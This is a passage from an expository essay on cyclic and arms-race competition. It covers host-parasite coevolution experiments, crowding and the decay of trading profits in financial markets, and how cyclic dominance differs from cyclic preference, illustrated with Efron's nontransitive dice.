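This is fluctuating selection, and the types form a loop of four: parasite 1 beats host 1, host 1 beats parasite 2, parasite 2 beats host 2, and host 2 beats parasite 1. *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size* points out that the model is equivalent to matching pennies if population density is constant. In that game, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. No type is better on average than its alternative, so the contest has no transitive component.

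The gene-for-gene model came from research on plant diseases. In this model, hosts are either susceptible or resistant, and parasites can infect either a narrow or a broad range of hosts.

| | Susceptible host | Resistant host |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow parasite** | Infects | Fails |
| **Broad parasite** | Infects | Infects |

Resistance spreads among hosts while parasites with a narrow host range are common, and then parasites with a broad range spread because they can infect every host. If a new mutation lets hosts resist the broad parasite, the cycle repeats at a higher level of resistance and infectivity. *Human Management of a Wild Plant Modulates the Evolutionary Dynamics* explains that types in this model have a ranking because some resistance genes stop more parasites than others, and some infectivity genes let parasites infect more hosts. Hosts can therefore accumulate resistance,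 and parasites infectivity, in an arms race.

Trade-offs with reproduction can stop the escalation. Suppose each host meets one parasite, infection reduces a host's 100 potential offspring by 50, and resistance reduces them by 10. Resistance then benefits hosts only if more than 20 percent of parasites are narrow. If being broad reduces a parasite's output by 10 percent, it benefits the parasite only when more than 10 percent of hosts are resistant. Once broad parasites take over, resistance becomes a net disadvantage and hosts lose it. Narrow parasites then return, followed by resistant hosts. *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* notes that such trade-offs can lead either to lasting cycles like this or to a stable balance.

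A cycle therefore does not prove the matching-allele model. *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* uses mathematical models to argue that ecological feedbacks can also produce fluctuating selection, even when parasites do not need to match particular hosts.

### What time-shift experiments can show

In a time-shift experiment, biologists test hosts against parasites from the hosts' own past, present and future. In an arms race, parasites accumulate ways to infect, so later parasites should infect more of the hosts. Under fluctuating selection, the infection rate should rise and fall from earlier parasites to later ones.

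Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, worked out the fluctuating case for two matching types on each side. They assume that the share of each type swings around one half in a smooth wave, with amplitude A for hosts and A′ for parasites. If the parasites come from a time D later than the hosts, the average infection rate is

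½ + AA′ cos(2πD/T − C)

where T is the length of a cycle and C is the parasites' lag behind the hosts, as an angle. With amplitudes of 0.3 and a lag of an eighth of a cycle, the formula gives:

| When the parasites lived, relative to the hosts | Infection rate |
|---|---|
| Half a cycle earlier | 44% |
| A quarter of a cycle earlier | 44% |
| Same time | 56% |
| An eighth of a cycle later | 59% |
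| A quarter of a cycle later | 56% |
| Half a cycle later | 44% |
| A full cycle later | 56% |

The rate rises from a quarter of a cycle earlier to an eighth of a cycle later, just as it would in an arms race, so tests over short intervals can't distinguish the two. Mixing many generations in each sample also shrinks the swings, to about 40 percent of their true size if each sample spans half a cycle and to zero if each spans a full cycle.

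### Water fleas from pond mud

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, ran a time-shift experiment on a natural population. The water flea *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops it from reproducing, both leave dormant stages in mud. The researchers took two cores from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers, each covering two to four years, with the oldest up to about 39 years old. They hatched *Daphnia* from each layer and exposed them to bacteria from the same layer, the one below and the one above.

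On average, bacteria from the same layer as the *Daphnia* infected 65 percent of them, compared with 55 percent for bacteria from the past and 57 percent for bacteria from the future. In a simple arms race, the future bacteria should have done best. Bacteria from the same layer infected a larger share than those from the past at 10 of 13 depths, and a larger share than those from the future at 11.

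The overall effect was only just statistically significant, and it came from one of the two cores. The other core showed no significant average effect, but Decaestecker and colleagues had only one bacterial isolate per layer from it, compared with three per layer from the first. They suspect that differences among individual isolates obscured the pattern.

The result also depends on how far apart the layers are. In the model by Gandon and colleagues, parasites from the same time as their hosts do best only if they lag less than a quarter of a cycle behind them and the samples are suitably spaced. If the lag is an eighth of a cycle, the samples must be between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle apart. Gandon and colleagues infer that the bacterium can evolve faster than *Daphnia*, perhaps because it has shorter generations or more genetic variation.

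But shifts of one layer can't show that old types return. If *Daphnia* kept evolving entirely new types, and the bacteria lost the ability to infect earlier types as they adapted, same-layer bacteria would still do best. To confirm a cycle, we would need to see infection fall and then rise again over longer shifts.

Other evidence makes the matching-allele model plausible for these species. In the gene-for-gene model, resistance must be costly for susceptible hosts to persist, but *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* found few signs of such costs. It also suggests that the particular pairing of host and parasite types has strong effects. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* later tracked changes in resistance in a natural *Daphnia* population, linked them to specific genes, and identified the locally dominant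 type of *Pasteuria* as a major cause.

The pond bacteria showed no trend in their ability to infect *Daphnia* of their own time, but more recent bacteria produced more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction more. Decaestecker and colleagues suggest that different genes control these traits. The parasite may therefore have become better at exploiting infected hosts without becoming more infectious.

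A virus and the antibodies against it can also adapt to each other inside one person. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose blood plasma from 1990 could neutralize neither the 1977 strain of the virus nor the 1990 strain. A year later, the patient's plasma contained antibodies that neutralized the 1990 strain but still not the 1977 one.

### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

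Biologists can follow coevolution more closely with phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because they can freeze both the phages and the bacteria and revive them later. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, early experiments, mostly on *E. coli*, often lasted only between half a round and one and a half rounds of resistance and counter-adaptation before the bacteria evolved a resistance that the phage could not overcome.

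The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage Φ2 keep adapting to each other for longer. Buckling and Rainey found in 2002 that phages from a later time than the bacteria infected more of them than phages from the same time did, while phages from an earlier time infected fewer. Gandon and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with an arms race because it held over intervals much longer than a few generations.

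Hall and colleagues (2011) found in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* that this arms race slows down. They combined infection tests with data on the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which affects what the phage can infect. Fluctuating selection persisted throughout and became more important as the arms race slowed. They attribute the change to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist, for both bacteria and phage.

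Brockhurst and Koskella (2013), in *Experimental coevolution of species interactions*, explain how these harmful effects of resistance could arise. Phages often attach to surface proteins that bacteria use to take in food or move, so a mutation that blocks the phage tends to impair those functions. After enough such mutations, another one does more harm than good, and no super-generalist can take over. This explanation is reasonable, but they note that few experiments have measured how the harmful effects of several mutations combine.

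A defence can also create a new weakness directly. Brockhurst and Koskella describe marine bacteria that became resistant to one phage but more susceptible to another. Similarly, mutants of the phage φ6 that could infect new hosts were worse at infecting their original ones.

Coevolution speeds up genetic change whether or not it produces lasting improvement. Φ2 phage genomes evolved twice as fast against evolving bacteria as against bacteria that researchers kept replacing with the ancestral type. Phages can also accumulate abilities. In another experiment, phage λ gained a new way to attach to *E. coli* by acquiring four mutations step by step, and could do so only after the bacteria had evolved particular forms of resistance.

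The balance between arms races and fluctuating selection depends on where the organisms live. When Gomez and Buckling moved *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 from rich liquid to soil, selection fluctuated from early on, probably because resistance lowers the bacteria's fitness more in soil. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that extra nutrients shifted coevolution away from fluctuation. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that wild phages on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse against those from four months earlier. Laboratory experiments with plentiful food may therefore make arms races look more common than they are in nature.

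### Sex as a defence against moving opponents

Sexual reproduction has a large disadvantage, which *Why Sex?* explains with a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith. In a population of constant size, each sexual female leaves on average one son and one daughter. An asexual mutant with as many surviving offspring leaves two daughters, so her line doubles every generation while it is rare. Starting from one female in a million, it would match the number of sexual females in about 20 generations.

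Parasites could prevent this. The members of an asexual line are nearly identical, so once the line is common, a parasite that adapts to one member can infect them all. Sexual parents have varied offspring, some of which the current parasites may be unable to infect. This resembles a mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors, which leaves an opponent no single shape to exploit. Sex also keeps gene variants in the population that may become useful again. This matters little in an arms race, where old variants do not regain their advantage. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* says that only fluctuating selection favours sex.

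Morran and colleagues tested the idea on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-Parasite Coevolution Selects for Biparental Sex* (2011). Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilize themselves or mate with males (outcrossing). The researchers exposed the worms for 30 generations to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that kills them. In one treatment, the bacteria came from an unchanged stock every generation. In another, the researchers collected bacteria from dead worms and used them to infect the next generation, so the bacteria could evolve too.

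Outcrossing increased at first in both treatments, but it stayed high only when the bacteria could evolve. Worms that could only fertilize themselves went extinct quickly against the evolving bacteria, while outcrossing populations survived. The comparison with unchanged bacteria shows that the parasite had to keep adapting, not just be dangerous, to maintain outcrossing. A follow-up, *Temporal dynamics of outcrossing and host mortality rates in host-pathogen experimental coevolution*, found that deaths in the mixed populations rose over the first ten generations, when outcrossing was rare, and fell after it became common.

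The bacterial strain in this experiment kills about 90 percent of its hosts, and later work shows that this deadliness matters. In *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) started with populations in which 95 percent of the worms could only outcross and 5 percent could also fertilize themselves, and exposed the worms to four strains of *Serratia* for 24 generations. Self-fertilization spread whenever the bacteria were dead or could not evolve. When the bacteria could evolve, self-fertilization stayed rare with the deadliest strains but spread with the milder ones. Slowinski and colleagues point out that many natural parasites are probably too mild to maintain sex in this way.

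In *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, sexually produced offspring were twice as resistant as asexual ones to parasites that had coevolved with their parents. For a rough calculation, suppose this means they are half as likely to catch the infection, and that infection sterilizes its victims. If 60 percent of asexual offspring catch it, 40 percent can still reproduce, compared with 70 percent of sexual offspring. But an asexual mother has twice as many daughters, so she has 80 who can reproduce for every 70 a sexual mother has. Sex has the advantage only if more than two thirds of asexual offspring catch the infection. If infection only halves a victim's reproduction, asexual mothers keep the advantage even when all their offspring catch it.

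Parasites can even work against outcrossing. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (2013), Masri, Schulte and colleagues let *C. elegans* coevolve with a different bacterium in two experiments. Outcrossing males became less common because the parasite harmed them more than hermaphrodites. In the wild, *C. elegans* mostly fertilizes itself, so the laboratory results show that coevolving parasites can maintain sex, but not that they usually do.

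### When the cycles end

The cycles may not last even when parasites must match their hosts. Costa, Czuppon and Forien (2026), in *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction*, modelled two types of prey and two types of predator, each of which hunts only one type of prey. The same equations can describe hosts and parasites. Earlier models with lasting cycles usually fixed the population sizes or left out competition among the predators. Costa and colleagues included competition within each species, and in most of their analysis they assumed that the predators also had other food.

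A rare prey type still spreads when few predators can catch it, and then the predator that can catch it spreads too. But the cycles do not continue indefinitely. When all four types can coexist, the takeovers follow each other faster and faster until all the types are common. The populations then approach a steady balance, though the proof of this last step uses a slightly modified model. For other parameters, one of the two species dies out. The model has a fixed set of types, however, so it doesn't rule out continual adaptation when new types keep appearing.

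Outside changes can keep a contest going, as summer heat and crowding seem to do for the side-blotched lizards, but they can also slow it. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports an experiment that moved *P. fluorescens* and its phage between rich and poor food. When conditions changed quickly, helpful mutations had trouble spreading through the population before conditions changed again, and the arms race slowed.

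A second parasite can also disrupt the cycle between a host and a parasite. Auld, Hall and Duffy (2012), in *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen*, studied a North American *Daphnia* that suffers from both *Pasteuria* and a more common yeast. Resistance to one was unrelated to resistance to the other, so a yeast epidemic could change which *Daphnia* types are common regardless of how well they resist *Pasteuria*.

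Many palaeontologists think that climate and other physical changes drive more evolution over millions of years than contests between species do. This is called the court jester hypothesis. The two causes can also work together. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* describes an older theory by William Diller Matthew, whose main example was horses. Matthew argued that harsh northern climates produced hardier animals, which then moved south and drove weaker competitors to extinction.

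## Financial markets: crowding and the decay of trading profits

A trading strategy can use up its own profits as it spreads, much as a parasite uses up the hosts it can infect. Suppose a stock predictably rises on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, which pushes the price up a day early and leaves less of a rise for Friday. The strategy then earns less, even though nobody has found a counter to it.

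### How followers use up a profit

A hypothetical strategy returns 10 percent a year on a very small investment, and its return falls by one percentage point for each billion dollars that funds put into it. If they invest C billion dollars in total, it returns 10 − C percent a year.

| Investors | Total invested | Return | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fund that maximizes its profit | $5 billion | 5% | $250 million |
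| Nine competing funds | $9 billion | 1% | $90 million |
| Funds that reinvest until the profit is gone | $10 billion | 0% | 0 |

The single fund stops at $5 billion because a sixth billion would lower the return on all its money to 4 percent and its profit to $240 million. Nine competing funds invest more in total because each bears only part of the fall in returns that it causes. If the other eight have invested $1 billion each, a ninth fund with c billion earns 2 − c percent, and its profit is highest when c is 1. Each fund then makes $10 million. They could make about $28 million each if they limited their total investment to $5 billion, but any one of them could make $77 million by raising its own stake to $2.8 billion while the others kept to the limit.

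Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* calculates how much trading reduces a price rise confined to a single period. One trader who maximizes profit cuts the rise in half. When N traders compete, 1/(N + 1) of it remains, so it disappears only when there are many of them. Farmer, who had traded professionally, doubts that traders can find the best amount to invest, because their estimates of profitability can easily be wrong by a factor of two. But even a single trader can eliminate the profit by continuing to reinvest.

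Traders call this crowding, and it is a form of negative frequency dependence, with invested money in place of population. It is easy to confuse with cyclic dominance or an arms race because a once-profitable strategy stops working in all three.

| Process | Why the profit falls | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative frequency dependence | Too many traders use the same strategy | Some of them leave |
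| Cyclic dominance | A rival strategy feeds on it | A third strategy drives out the rival |
| Arms race | Rivals are faster or better informed | Only catching up with them |

### Markets as ecosystems

Farmer treats strategies as species and the capital invested in them as their populations. A table of gains records how much each strategy earns because of each other one. In his model, a trader profits by buying before others buy and loses by buying at the same time as they do. Traders with the same strategy therefore always hurt each other. This includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, although many people believe that trend followers benefit from company. (A trader who buys first and then persuades others to follow does benefit.)

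If traders reinvest their profits, capital in Farmer's model follows the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. Capital can settle, cycle or fluctuate chaotically, depending on the numbers in the table. Money must also come in from outside, through dividends or from people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as needing cash. Farmer compares these people to plants and speculators to the animals that live on them.

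*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate the stock's value from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers extrapolate recent price changes. Noise traders buy and sell mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap.

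All three strategies earn about 2 percent a year, the same as holding the stock, when noise traders have 43 percent of the wealth, value investors 34 percent and trend followers 23 percent. The next table shows how each group's return changes near this point as any one group's share of the wealth grows. The entry of −19.3, for example, means that one more percentage point of wealth in trend following lowers trend followers' return by about 0.19 points.

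| Effect on the return of | Noise traders grow | Value investors grow | Trend followers grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value investors | 26.6 | −10.6 | 22.4 |
| Trend followers | 11.1 | 15.2 | −19.3 |

The numbers on the diagonal are negative because each strategy's returns fall as it grows. The other numbers are all positive, which surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. They explain that a strategy that grows too large distorts the price, and the other two strategies profit from the distortion.

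The relationships between strategies change with how wealth is divided among them. When value investors hold 55 percent of the wealth, growth in trend following lowers value investors' return, while trend followers still gain from growth in value investing, so trend followers now prey on value investors. This market therefore has no fixed payoff matrix to split, so we can't calculate its cyclic share the way we could for the Pokémon decks.

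The model does contain loops. When trend followers hold 80 percent of the wealth, value investors 15 percent and noise traders 5 percent:

- value investors exploit noise traders, whose mistakes prices later correct;
- trend followers exploit the price patterns that value investors create;
- noise traders exploit the extra volatility that trend followers create.

Scholl and colleagues consider a market so dominated by trend followers unrealistic, except perhaps in rare, extreme conditions. But loops also occur at other mixes of strategies, and long simulations spend much of their time at those mixes. A link in such a loop means only that one strategy earns more when the other is present, not that it would displace the other.

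Wealth also does not appear to rotate among the three groups. From most starting points, it drifts on average towards the equal-return mix. In one 200-year run, the wealth of value investors and trend followers rose and fell together, whereas in a rotation we would expect one to grow at the other's expense. Scholl and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real markets have Lotka–Volterra oscillations.

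The simulated market hardly settles, either. After 200 years, the wealth shares were often still more than 20 percent away from equilibrium, because luck has a larger effect on returns than small differences in skill. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Confirming an advantage of d in this ratio, at two standard deviations of confidence, takes about (2/d)² years, which is four years for an advantage of 1 and 400 years for an advantage of 0.1. If investors test 20 worthless strategies, there is a better than one in three chance that at least one will look good at this level of confidence. Capital therefore flows to lucky traders as well as skilled ones.

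Data on real markets is scarcer, because researchers rarely have records that identify who traded with whom. The 2024 review *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* cites evidence that trend followers and value investors coexist. It also describes models in which traders enter when trading is profitable and leave when they lose money, so their number stays near the point where profits vanish. Negative frequency dependence, in which a strategy earns less as more traders use it, is enough to produce this result without a nontransitive loop among strategies.

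### What happens after publication

Academic journals offer a way to test whether followers use up profits, because publication tells many traders about a pattern at once. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 earlier studies, such as a company's size or its stock's recent performance. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the worst. (To sell short is to borrow a stock and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less.)

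| Period | Average length | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.58% a month |
| After that data ends, before publication | 56 months | 26% lower |
| After publication | 156 months | 58% lower |

McLean and Pontiff use the timing of the fall in returns to separate three explanations for such patterns. If researchers found the patterns by luck, the returns should vanish as soon as the original data ends. If the returns compensated investors for risk, they should survive publication, because investors would still dislike the risk. If the patterns came from wrong prices, the returns should fall once traders learn about the patterns and correct the prices.

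Luck accounts for at most 26 percentage points of the decline, since some traders probably learned of the patterns before publication. This leaves at least 32 points for traders who acted on the published research. The returns did not disappear entirely, and they held up best among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where exploiting a pattern is harder. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, as did short selling of those predicted to do poorly. Returns on each pattern also moved more closely with returns on patterns already published, which suggests that the same traders were using them all. This is stronger evidence of crowding than the fall in returns alone, which could have had unrelated causes.

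One such reason is cheaper trading. In 2001, American stock exchanges finished switching from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents, which allowed smaller gaps between buying and selling prices. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, studied about 200 patterns whose average return fell from a peak of 1.6 percent a month around 2000 to 0.3 percent two decades later. They attribute 61 percent of this decline to the switch to cents, 11 percent to publication and 28 percent to general changes in the market. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, reports the same 61 percent from a 2024 version of the paper.

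The 61 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. It measures the decline from the peak, which exaggerates how much there is to explain. The regression also gives each calendar year its own average, so it can estimate the effect of the switch only by comparing months within 2001. Much else was changing that year, in the middle of the dot-com crash.

Cheaper trading and crowding are largely compatible explanations, because lower costs let more money follow a pattern. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* finds that returns on prominent patterns roughly halved after the switch, and ties the decline to growth in hedge fund assets, short selling and trading volume. However, Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?* describes a later study by Auer and Rottmann that revisited this work and found no robust decline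 in the United States or most other markets. The role of cheaper trading is therefore still disputed.

### Slow discovery and surviving profits

Traders seem to take decades to use up some patterns. Chicago Booth describes a 2024 working paper in which Benjamin Marrow and Stefan Nagel searched nearly a century of stock returns using only the data available to investors at each date. Their model found three well-known patterns long before the influential papers about them:

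| Pattern | Visible in the data by | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's losers beat last month's winners | 1950s | 1990 |
| Winners over 3–12 months keep winning (momentum) | 1960s | 1993 |
| Losers over 3–5 years later beat winners | Early 1970s | 1985 |

All three weakened as more investors traded on them, and momentum had mostly disappeared by 2008. "Visible" here means visible to a modern statistical method, which investors in the 1960s probably could not have run. Farmer suggests that delay also occurs because capital takes time to grow. At 25 percent a year, a fund needs about 30 years to turn a million dollars into a billion.

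The pattern in the last row has occasionally grown stronger again since publication. We would expect this if traders had left and crowding had eased, but changes in market conditions could also explain it.

Some profit survives publication, at least on paper. In *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) measured the alpha of 177 published patterns with data up to 2023. Alpha is the return beyond what a strategy's exposure to the overall market would explain. Average alpha fell after publication but remained clearly positive.

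However, an investor who wants to collect this alpha has to decide how to split money between the pattern and the market as a whole. The usual calculation uses the split that turned out best in hindsight. When Gonçalves and colleagues chose the split from data before publication, average alpha was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Investors therefore have little reason to trade on a single published pattern, which may be why the profit on paper survives. Funds that combine many patterns can still make money, but uncertainty makes them trade too cautiously to eliminate that profit.

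Trading costs reduce profits further. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) finds that the average published pattern earns only 0.13 percent a month after costs, even with methods that keep costs down, and that returns tend to shrink further over time. This resembles the example of the nine funds, where competition leaves a small profit but gives a tenth fund little reason to enter.

### The losses of August 2007

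Crowding can also cause sudden losses. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds reported losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month so far. They were quantitative funds, which choose stocks by computer model. Most were also market-neutral, meaning they balanced the stocks they owned against stocks they had sold short, so that general market moves would have little effect on them. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, although the market barely moved. The losses continued on 9 August and partly reversed the next day.

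Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, propose the following explanation:

1. A large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments.
2. It sold the stocks it owned, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the stocks it had sold short, which pushed theirs up.
3. Funds with similar portfolios lost money on both sides.
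4. They closed positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction.
5. When the selling stopped, prices recovered, but funds that had already closed positions missed part of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo think years of crowding had made the funds more fragile. As profits shrank, funds borrowed more to maintain the returns their investors expected. For example, if a strategy's return falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, a fund has to invest five dollars for every dollar of its own to keep earning 10 percent, ignoring interest. A 4 percent loss on the portfolio then costs investors 20 percent. To look for earlier signs of trouble, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. It showed no stress in August 1998, when a crisis hit hedge funds that traded bonds, but it deteriorated year by year after that.

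In a follow-up paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs in transaction records that funds had begun closing such positions in July and continued until the end of the year. They also simulated a simple form of market making, which earns money by buying when others sell and selling when others buy. The simulated strategy lost money that week but made money before and after, which suggests that real market makers pulled back starting on 8 August and left fewer buyers for the stocks that funds were selling. All this evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, and they call their explanation speculative.

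If they are right, the funds lost money because they were too similar. Nobody had designed a strategy to beat them, the way researchers did against KataGo, and the rebound suggests that the funds' models had not become obsolete overnight. Negative frequency dependence explains the episode better than either a loop or an arms race. Crowding can reduce a return gradually for years and then cause a large loss within days. The example of the nine funds, in which each new billion lowers the return by one percentage point, leaves out that sudden loss.

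### The race to trade first

Traders can respond to a shrinking profit by trying to capture it sooner. *Anomaly Time* (Bowles, Reed and colleagues, 2019) used a database of the exact dates on which companies' accounting information became public. Trading on patterns based on this information earned most of its returns in the first 30 days after an announcement, and all of them within 120 days. In recent years, most of the returns came in the first five days. Hedge funds that reacted faster also performed better later.

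This looks like an arms race. A fund that trades after two days beats one that waits ten, and a fund that trades within an hour beats both. Faster funds beat slower ones, so there is no loop in which the slowest fund beats the fastest. Farmer's model has a similar ranking among trend followers. Those who look back over a short period can profit in a market full of those who look back over a longer one, but long-period followers lose money in a market full of short-period ones.

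Trading faster doesn't necessarily make competing funds richer. If every fund halves its reaction time, they still trade in the same order, but all of them have paid for faster systems. Farmer similarly suggests that traders who try to work out each other's strategies may need increasingly complicated strategies "just to stay even", and calls this a red-queen effect.

A direct test would have new traders compete against old ones, as biologists do when they pit bacteria against their thawed ancestors. Running a new strategy on old prices is a poor substitute, because the new trades can't change the old prices. The strategy's designer may also have learned from those prices. The evidence for an arms race in speed is good, but it is indirect without such a test.

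The evidence is stronger for negative frequency dependence than for cyclic dominance. It includes the fall in returns after publication, the accompanying changes in trading and probably the losses of 2007. The evidence for cyclic dominance is mainly the loops in Scholl and colleagues' simulation. The occasional revival of an old pattern doesn't establish a real cycle, because crowding alone would also produce it.

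### Does AI speed up the decay?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that trading with AI defeats itself when many funds adopt it. Funds that train similar models on the same data find the same patterns and use them up together. In Meng and Chen's model, the time for a pattern's profit to fall by half is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which the profit would fade anyway and δ is the extra decay caused by AI. They set θ at 0.012 per month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. They then assume that 70 percent of institutions use AI and that the correlation between their signals is about 0.6, and the half-life drops to 18 months. For this to happen, δ has to be about 0.027, so AI adds more than twice the decay that would have occurred without it.

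The 18-month figure follows from these assumptions and was not measured. The paper's section on empirical validation relies on simulations that Meng and Chen adjusted to match real data. For instance, the reported 42 percent increase in the similarity of institutions' portfolios between 2013 and 2024 comes from simulated portfolios. The starting half-life is also uncertain. Meng and Chen base it on McLean and Pontiff, who compared average returns before and after publication and knew of no theory of how long the decay should take.

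Measurements suggest that newer patterns fade more, although this evidence is not specific to AI. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the drop in a strategy's Sharpe ratio after the original study is five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Traders may be copying published strategies more quickly, or researchers may be reporting more patterns that arose by chance. According to Chicago Booth, Marrow and Nagel say that technology has helped investors learn faster. But cheaper trading, better databases and ordinary computing could have had the same effect as AI. A better test of AI's effect would compare patterns that AI-using funds trade heavily with similar patterns they mostly ignore.

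If AI does speed up the decay, it could do so through crowding or through something closer to an arms race. In Meng and Chen's model, the AI systems find the same signals, and this crowding leads to a "Red Queen equilibrium" in which all the institutions pay for AI and none gains an advantage. A fund in that position could do better by looking for different signals, even with a weaker model. In an arms race, better models find every pattern first, so a fund with a weaker model would gain little by looking for different signals.

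## Cyclic dominance among strategies is not cyclic preference in an agent

A fund that drops one trading pattern for another and later returns to the first may have wanted the highest return all along, while crowding changed which pattern earned it. Observers may mistake this switching for indecision, and they often make a similar mistake about games. They reason that because paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, a player must prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors.

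A player like that would have cyclic preferences, meaning that one agent, with its options fully described, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out with an axiom of transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the reasoning were right, everyone who plays rock-paper-scissors to win would violate the axiom.

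### Where the confusion appears

Online encyclopedias give rock-paper-scissors as an example of a preference loop, and people on discussion forums offer it as a counterexample to the claim that rational preferences are transitive. *Non-transitive Dice*, on the mathematics site Cut-the-Knot, explains that no die in such a set is "most preferable" because there is always another die that beats it. This treats the fact that one die beats another as if it were a person's preference for the winning die.

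Poddiakov's *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?* takes the same step deliberately. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called intransitivity "the epitome of irrationality", so Poddiakov asks whether mathematicians who study dice that beat each other in a circle are irrational. They obviously aren't, and Poddiakov concludes that the transitivity axiom is not universal. But the version of the axiom that Poddiakov says the dice violate concerns dominance, which is a different relation from preference.

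The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. According to Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, the economist Anand replied in 1993 that we could equally well compare preferences to matches between sports teams, where a low-ranked team may have the right line-up to beat the top one. Veit says Anand's point was only that neither comparison settles the question, not that preferences are like matches. This is a fair reply to Davidson, but a loop among teams is not evidence of a loop in anyone's preferences. A supporter can still rank the same teams from favourite to least favourite.

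### Beating and preferring

"Beats" relates two strategies that meet. Preference ranks options for one agent, given what that agent believes. Suppose you expect your opponent to throw rock 40 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 30 percent, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1:

- paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

If you prefer paper to rock, rock to scissors, and paper to scissors, your preferences form an ordinary ranking, even though scissors beats paper. If you then come to expect your opponent to play paper 40 percent of the time and rock and scissors 30 percent each, your ranking becomes scissors, paper, rock. Your ranking changed because your beliefs did, but neither ranking contains a loop.

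The same holds for every payoff matrix, however cyclic. Given a belief about the opponent, each strategy i has an expected payoff Σ_j A_ij p_j, where p_j is the probability that the opponent plays j. These payoffs are single numbers, so ranking strategies by them can produce ties but not cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, you are indifferent among the throws if the opponent mixes equally. You would also be indifferent if the opponent could read your mind, because every throw would lose.

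Your choices can look cyclic when the allowed throws change. If both players may throw only rock or paper, you would choose paper. If both may throw only paper or scissors, you would choose scissors, and if only scissors or rock, rock. These choices form a loop, but they come from three different games. Throwing paper against an opponent who cannot throw scissors is a different option from throwing paper against one who can.

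### Efron's dice

Dice are a harder case, because a die seems to be the same object whatever it is rolled against. Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, designed a set of four that Martin Gardner made famous in *Scientific American* in 1970:

| Die | Faces | Beats | Chance of winning | Average roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | B | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | C | 2/3 | 3 |
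| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | D | 2/3 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | A | 2/3 | 3 |

A beats B whenever it rolls a 4, and B beats C whenever C rolls a 2. C beats D if it rolls a 6, with probability 1/3, or if it rolls a 2 while D rolls a 1, also with probability 1/3. D beats A if it rolls a 5, with probability 1/2, or if it rolls a 1 while A rolls a 0, with probability 1/6.

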